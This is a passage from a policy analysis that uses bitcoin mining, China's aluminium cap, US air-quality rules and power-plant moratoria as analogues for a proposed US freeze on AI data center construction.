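Mining machines are also cheap and easy to operate. An Antminer S21 Pro, a recent model, costs about $6,300 and draws about 3.5 kilowatts, based on figures from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. A gigawatt of them would cost $1.8 billion, compared with $30 billion for the computing hardware in a gigawatt of AI data centers. Miners can house them in simple sheds with fans and don't have to answer customers' requests in real time.

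Miners and AI companies also choose sites differently. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, a year's electricity costs about a quarter of the purchase price for the Antminer and about 2% for a B200. Miners therefore go wherever power is cheapest, while AI companies will pay a lot more for power they can have soon. That gives AI companies a stronger reason to avoid a freeze by moving, even though they have fewer places to go.

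The places that took in Chinese miners could not always support them. Kazakhstan's share of global mining more than doubled between April and August 2021, but power outages and an internet shutdown then forced miners to suspend work. The government raised taxes and cracked down on unregistered miners. By mid-2026 the country had about 15 EH/s of mining capacity, down from a peak of 27. Capacity that moves quickly to a small grid may not be able to stay there.

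Ethiopia's policy is closer to a data center moratorium, because the country stopped issuing new mining permits in mid-2025 but let existing miners continue. A year later its hashrate was 35% higher, though below its peak of about 27.5 EH/s. Philpot thinks the freeze has finally capped growth, but this is hard to confirm because low bitcoin prices were shrinking the whole network at the time.

Many mining sites are becoming AI data centers. Listed mining companies have announced more than $70 billion of contracts for AI and similar computing, according to Philpot. During a freeze, a mining site with a grid connection could be very valuable if the law allowed conversion. The federal bill would probably prevent conversion, but a local ban on new buildings might not.

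### Why bitcoin is a poor guide to compute prices

When the Bitcoin network lost 38% of its computing power, the output of new bitcoins did not fall by the same share. The software fixes the reward for each block and, every 2,016 blocks (roughly two weeks), adjusts the difficulty of the guessing game so that a block takes about ten minutes on average, however many machines are running.

If 38% of the machines disappear overnight, blocks at first take about 16 minutes. After the software lowers the difficulty, they take ten minutes again, and the remaining machines produce as many coins as the larger network did. Ignoring transaction fees, a miner's daily income per unit of hashrate is

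$$p_h = \frac{R \times P}{H}$$

where $R$ is the number of new coins a day, $P$ is the price of a coin and $H$ is the total hashrate. If $H$ falls by 38% and the coin price stays the same, income per machine rises by 61%.

The earlier price formula gives the same increase for compute when the elasticity of demand is 1. The two match because, under bitcoin's rules, total payments to miners don't depend on how much computing they do, so when fewer machines run, each earns proportionally more. AI has no such rule, and no software update would replace the answers and experiments lost in a shortage.

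Miners outside China earned more from the same machines because China had shut down their competitors. Owners of finished data centers would benefit in much the same way during a construction freeze.

### New York's 2022 mining moratorium

New York passed a far narrower law in November 2022, which barred the state for two years from issuing air permits for fossil-fuel power plants that supplied on-site bitcoin mines. The law exempted applications already filed, and miners who bought power from the grid could keep building. It also required the state to study the industry's environmental effects, as the state is now doing for large data centers under Hochul's order.

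New York had 9.8% of American hashrate at the end of 2021, or about 3.7% of the world's. The law covered only part of this mining and let existing plants keep running. American hashrate grew from 71 EH/s in January 2022 to about 345 EH/s in mid-2026, so the law didn't hold back the national industry. There seems to be no good measure of how many projects it stopped in New York or where they went. It may have prevented some old power plants from reopening as mines, which was its main purpose.

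### China's cap on aluminium smelting

Aluminium is a better test of a lasting limit in a country that dominates an industry. China makes about 60% of the world's new aluminium and has capped the industry. Its smelters draw around 67 gigawatts day and night, about 70 times the IT power of Colossus 2.

The government set the cap in 2017, when companies were building smelters faster than the power system could support them. It allows about 45 million tonnes of capacity a year. Anyone who builds a smelter has to close an old one of the same size, according to Reuters (2026).

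Sources disagree about how much capacity the government shut down. Reuters cites an industry official who counted 5.4 million tonnes of illegal capacity and 6.2 million of "non-compliant" capacity by the end of 2017. *Special Review for National Day* (2025), from the metals information company Shanghai Metals Market, puts the total at nearly 32 million. That figure is hard to believe, since the whole country had only about 42 million tonnes of capacity and output kept rising.

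#### Years of room to grow

The cap was well above what China was producing. Smelters made 36.1 million tonnes in 2018 and 43.1 million in 2024, according to SMM. Output growth slowed from nearly 10% a year between 2013 and 2017 to about 3% afterwards. Output didn't reach the cap for years, so weaker demand from construction probably contributed to the slowdown.

China's aluminium output passed 45 million tonnes in 2025, according to Mysteel's *NBS*, a summary of official statistics. It grew another 2.2% in the first half of 2026, according to AlCircle's *Aluminium nears 46Mt, exceeds 45Mt cap?*. Output can slightly exceed the 45-million-tonne cap because the cap applies to smelters' rated capacity, and operators have found ways to get more metal from the same equipment. The consultancy AZ Global estimated that smelters were running at 99.7% of their effective capacity in August.

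This delay resembles what happened in Ireland, where data centers kept growing under old grid contracts. Limiting American data centers to their present power would be much tighter from the start than China's limit on smelters, which left them room to grow about 25% from their 2018 level. AI companies would have used up that much room in a few months.

#### Margins and the price of permission

Smelters have become very profitable. *2026年铝产业链投资展望*, a brokerage report by 徐 and 孟 (2025), put the industry's profit at more than 4,500–5,000 yuan a tonne in November 2025, nearly a quarter of the price of the metal. Much of this profit came from cheaper raw materials, so not all of it was scarcity rent. China did not cap production of alumina, the powder that smelters turn into metal, and a glut pushed its price down. The Iran war then caused a worldwide shortage of aluminium and record margins in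 the spring of 2026, according to Mining Weekly's *China's aluminium output surge tests capacity and demand limits*.

With smelting capacity fixed, alumina suppliers had to compete for too few customers. Chip makers could be in a similar position during a freeze.

Imports limited how much Chinese buyers had to pay. *Industry Report for Project 618* (2025), which the metals consultancy CRU prepared for a smelting company, shows that the Shanghai price rose 41% in yuan from 2018 to 2024, while the London price rose 15% in dollars. A weaker yuan explains part of the difference. China now needs one or two million tonnes a year more than it makes, and imports the rest. Companies could likewise rent foreign compute during an American freeze, if enough were available.

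Because a new smelter needs an old one's capacity, that capacity became something companies could sell. Three deals show what they paid:

| Deal | Capacity, tonnes a year | Price per tonne of annual capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Yankuang Keao, September 2017 | 140,000 | 10,014 yuan |
| Chalco to a sister company, February 2019 | 190,000 | 5,000 yuan |
| Chalco to Yunnan Aluminium, November 2020 | 135,000 | 3,990 yuan |

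The first price comes from SMM's *Aluminum Capacity Swap Quota Prices Rise Sharply* (2017). The other two are calculated from the totals in SMM's *Chinalco to move 190,000 mt of aluminium capacity to the south* (2019) and AlCircle's *Chalco to sell 135,000tpa aluminium smelting capacity quota to Yunnan Aluminium*.

Prices may have fallen because the industry still had room under the cap. The last two deals were also between companies in the same state-owned group, so they are weak evidence of a market price. At late-2025 profit margins, a smelter could have earned back the 2019 price in about a year.

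None of the main American moratorium proposals has a trading rule like this. If one did, the owner of an old 50-megawatt data center could close it and sell the right to build another of the same size. That would keep total power fixed while letting better sites and buildings replace worse ones. It would also give companies valuable rights only because they built early.

#### More efficient plants, and what that is worth

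The swap rule brought in newer technology. In the 2000s Chinese smelters used about 14,000 kilowatt-hours to make a tonne of aluminium. *铝产业高质量发展实施方案（2025—2027年）*, the Chinese government's current plan for the industry, keeps the cap and requires replacement smelters to use no more than 13,000 kilowatt-hours per tonne. It also sets a target for at least 30% of capacity to meet a higher efficiency benchmark by 2027.

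The cap doesn't explain all of the efficiency gain, since the government also set efficiency standards and made inefficient smelters pay more for electricity. The gain is also small. Going from 14,000 to 13,000 kilowatt-hours saves 7%, which AI chips achieve in a little over two months at their recent pace of improvement. The same one-for-one rule that holds aluminium output nearly flat would therefore let the compute in a fixed amount of data center power nearly double in two years.

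#### Moving inland, then abroad

The cap first moved smelters from one part of China to another. CRU expects Shandong, a coastal province that relies on coal, to fall from 17% of national output in 2024 to 11% in 2028, while Yunnan, which has abundant hydropower, rises from 12% to 18%. One company plans to replace a 580,000-tonne smelter in Henan with one in Xinjiang, according to Argus' *China's Wanji to build aluminium capacity replacement* (2025). The new smelter is due about 21 months after construction starts, which is close to the time it takes to build a large data center.

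Chinese companies expanded abroad as they neared the cap at home. Reuters reports that a Chinese-backed smelter in Indonesia with 480,000 tonnes of capacity started up in 2025, eight years after China set the cap, and that another shipped its first metal to the United States in March 2026. A third Indonesian smelter, with a Chinese partner, opened its first 500,000 tonnes of capacity in December 2025, according to S&P Global. The head of an international industry association told S&P Global that the cap was pushing Chinese companies abroad. In its plan, the Chinese government also encourages them to invest in countries that have the ore.

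Indonesia also attracted smelters because Chinese nickel companies had already built industrial parks there with power plants and ports, so smelters could be added quickly. In Angola, a Chinese consortium reused equipment from China, probably from a smelter that had closed to make way for a new one.

Little production has moved so far. CRU lists Indonesian projects that would add about 1.4 million tonnes between 2023 and 2028, or 3% of China's cap. Much larger projects are planned in Kazakhstan. CRU forecasts that China will still make 57% of the world's aluminium in 2028, down from 59% in 2024, and Chinese companies will own part of the rest.

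The most useful lesson for an American data center freeze is that a country can cap an industry for nine years without losing its leading position. This was easier for China because it set the cap above existing output and its rivals' output was growing slowly. Under a freeze, the American AI industry would face competitors whose capacity might double in a year.

### Factories under American air-quality rules

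Since the 1970s, the Clean Air Act has imposed stricter rules on polluting factories in U.S. counties with dirty air. The government classifies each county separately for each of several pollutants. If a county fails the standard for one, factories that emit it face the stricter rules, especially when they open or expand.

The economist Michael Greenstone used these differences in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity* (2002), which covers four pollutants and draws on 1.75 million observations of individual plants from the national census of manufacturing. Dirty counties were often old industrial areas that were declining anyway, so a simple comparison of strict and lax counties would be misleading. Greenstone therefore compared polluting plants with cleaner plants in the same county and with plants in the same industry elsewhere, and allowed for each plant's usual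 rate of growth.

Between 1972 and 1987, polluting industries in counties with strict rules lost about 590,000 jobs, $37 billion in capital and $75 billion of output (in 1987 dollars), relative to those in counties with lax rules. The job losses equaled roughly 3% of American manufacturing employment at the time.

Greenstone's method measures job losses relative to lax counties, so it can't distinguish jobs that were destroyed from jobs that moved. Suppose a strict county and a lax county each have 1,000 factory jobs. If the rules destroy 200 jobs in the strict county, the gap between the counties is 200. If 100 jobs move from the strict county to the lax one, the gap is also 200, because the strict county now has 900 and the lax county has 1,100. The country loses 200 jobs in the first case and none in the second.

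Miklian's comparison of data center projects in restricted and unrestricted counties has the same problem. To find out how much a local freeze reduces national capacity, a researcher would have to track whether individual companies built elsewhere.

Other studies suggest that some of the factories did move. Becker and Henderson, in *Effects of Air Quality Regulations on Polluting Industries* (2000), found that strict regulation of ozone pollution cut the number of new plants in major polluting industries by 26–45%, and that those industries shifted toward cleaner counties. Hanna (2010), in *US Environmental Regulation and FDI*, found that the rules led affected American multinationals to increase their foreign assets by about 5% and foreign output by about 9%. Neither study gives a relocation rate for data centers, but they make it unlikely that all the activity missing from strict counties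 disappeared rather than moved.

### How strict rules for new plants protect old ones

Strict rules for new plants make old ones more valuable. A power company may prefer to keep an old, exempt coal plant running rather than build a new one that needs expensive pollution controls.

In *Differential Environmental Regulation* (1993), Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue studied 44 American electric utilities from 1969 to 1983 and found that tougher regulation led utilities to keep plants longer. They did not find a significant effect of the older plants on total emissions, so the delay in replacing them may have done less environmental harm than critics feared.

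An old plant could lose its exemption if the owner made a "major modification," and owners and regulators spent decades arguing over what counted as one. In *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* (2012), Bushnell and Wolfram found that owners of vulnerable coal plants invested less in them when the government enforced the rule more aggressively, but found no clear effect on emissions.

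The federal data center bill could cause a similar dispute over the word "upgrading," and operators might put off improvements until a court settled it. Delay would hurt them more than it hurts a power company, because a coal plant loses little efficiency in five years, while an AI chip falls far behind newer ones. If the law clearly allowed chip replacement, operators could keep fairly new machines in aging buildings.

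### Limits on gas and nuclear power

Congress passed the Powerplant and Industrial Fuel Use Act in 1978, after natural gas shortages. The law barred new power plants from using oil or gas as their main fuel and placed similar limits on large industrial boilers, although companies could apply for exemptions. It also required existing power plants to stop burning gas by 1990, but Congress dropped that requirement in 1981.

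Coal was an obvious substitute for utilities. Official energy statistics show that their coal-fired generation rose by about half between 1978 and 1987, while their gas-fired generation fell by about a tenth. High oil and gas prices would have encouraged some of that switch without the law.

Price controls had discouraged companies from producing gas, and soon after Congress began to lift them in 1978, the shortage became a surplus. Congress didn't repeal the main restrictions until 1987, several years after the shortage had ended. Gas now produces more American electricity than any other fuel.

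A 1976 California law, still in force, bars new nuclear plants until the state's energy commission finds that the federal government has approved a proven way to dispose of highly radioactive waste permanently. The United States still has no permanent disposal site for waste from power plants. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1983, accepting that a state could refuse new plants on economic grounds.

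California's nuclear moratorium didn't stop reactors that companies were already building. Four of them, at San Onofre and Diablo Canyon, entered service between 1983 and 1986, so the state's nuclear capacity grew substantially during the moratorium. California has not approved a new reactor since the law passed. One project, Sundesert, was canceled in 1978 after legislators refused to exempt it.

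Even so, the moratorium may have blocked few other plants. Every reactor that American utilities ordered between 1974 and 1978 was later canceled, including those in states without a moratorium, mainly because costs had risen sharply and electricity demand had slowed. The moratorium may have lasted fifty years partly because few companies were eager to build reactors, but AI companies would fight a data center freeze much harder.

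California is not the only state with a nuclear moratorium. *Resolved*, a guide for competitive debaters by debatearguments, counts eight states that still enforce one, most with conditions attached. Wisconsin repealed its restrictions in 2016 and West Virginia in 2022, although the federal government had not solved the nuclear waste problem.

The Fuel Use Act ended because Congress could see that the shortage behind it was over. California can't meet its condition alone because it depends on another government. The federal data center bill falls in between, since its conditions are demanding but Congress would decide whether they had been met. A fixed end date avoids this problem, but the freeze might end before anyone has written the rules it was meant to allow time for.

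### Which cases are most like AI data centers

The table lists the cases from most to least similar to AI data centers. The order is a judgment, and a reader who cares mainly about one column could reasonably rank them differently.

| Industry | Mobility | Growth in demand or capacity | Control of key equipment | Technical change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI data centers | Work moves easily; new sites take about two years | Computing capacity up 2.6-fold in a year | TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced chips | Performance per watt up about 40% a year |
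| 1. Bitcoin mining | Machines moved within months | Hashrate up 18–98% a year in 2020–24 | Three companies make 99% of machines | Fast, with repeated generations of special chips |
| 2. Aluminium | Metal ships easily; new smelters take about two years | Output up about 10% a year before the cap | No similar bottleneck | Slow |
| 3. Polluting factories | New plants can choose another county | Mostly slow | No similar bottleneck | Mixed |
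| 4. Gas power plants | Must connect to the local grid or a long power line | Slow | Few turbine makers | Moderate |
| 5. Nuclear plants | As for gas, with fewer suitable sites | Orders collapsed | Few reactor makers | Slow |

This section starts with Bitcoin mining because, like AI, it depends on fast-changing chips from very few companies. Bitmain alone has 82% of the market for mining machines, according to CoinGeek. But miners relocate too easily to be a good guide to how fast AI companies could leave, and mining is useless for estimating prices because the supply of coins is fixed.

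Aluminium ranks second overall as a comparison, but it is the better one for a long national freeze. Smelters, like AI data centers, are expensive buildings that need a lot of steady power. Smelter owners took years to expand abroad, mostly because they still had room at home. AI companies would have less room and more money, so they would probably start moving sooner. They would still take longer than the six months bitcoin mining took to recover, because they would have to build the new sites first.

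None of these cases combined a freeze with a ban on exporting the equipment. China outlawed cryptocurrency mining, but its manufacturers kept supplying most of the world's mining machines, and its aluminium companies could take old smelting equipment to Angola. If China had banned these exports, far less of either industry could have moved.
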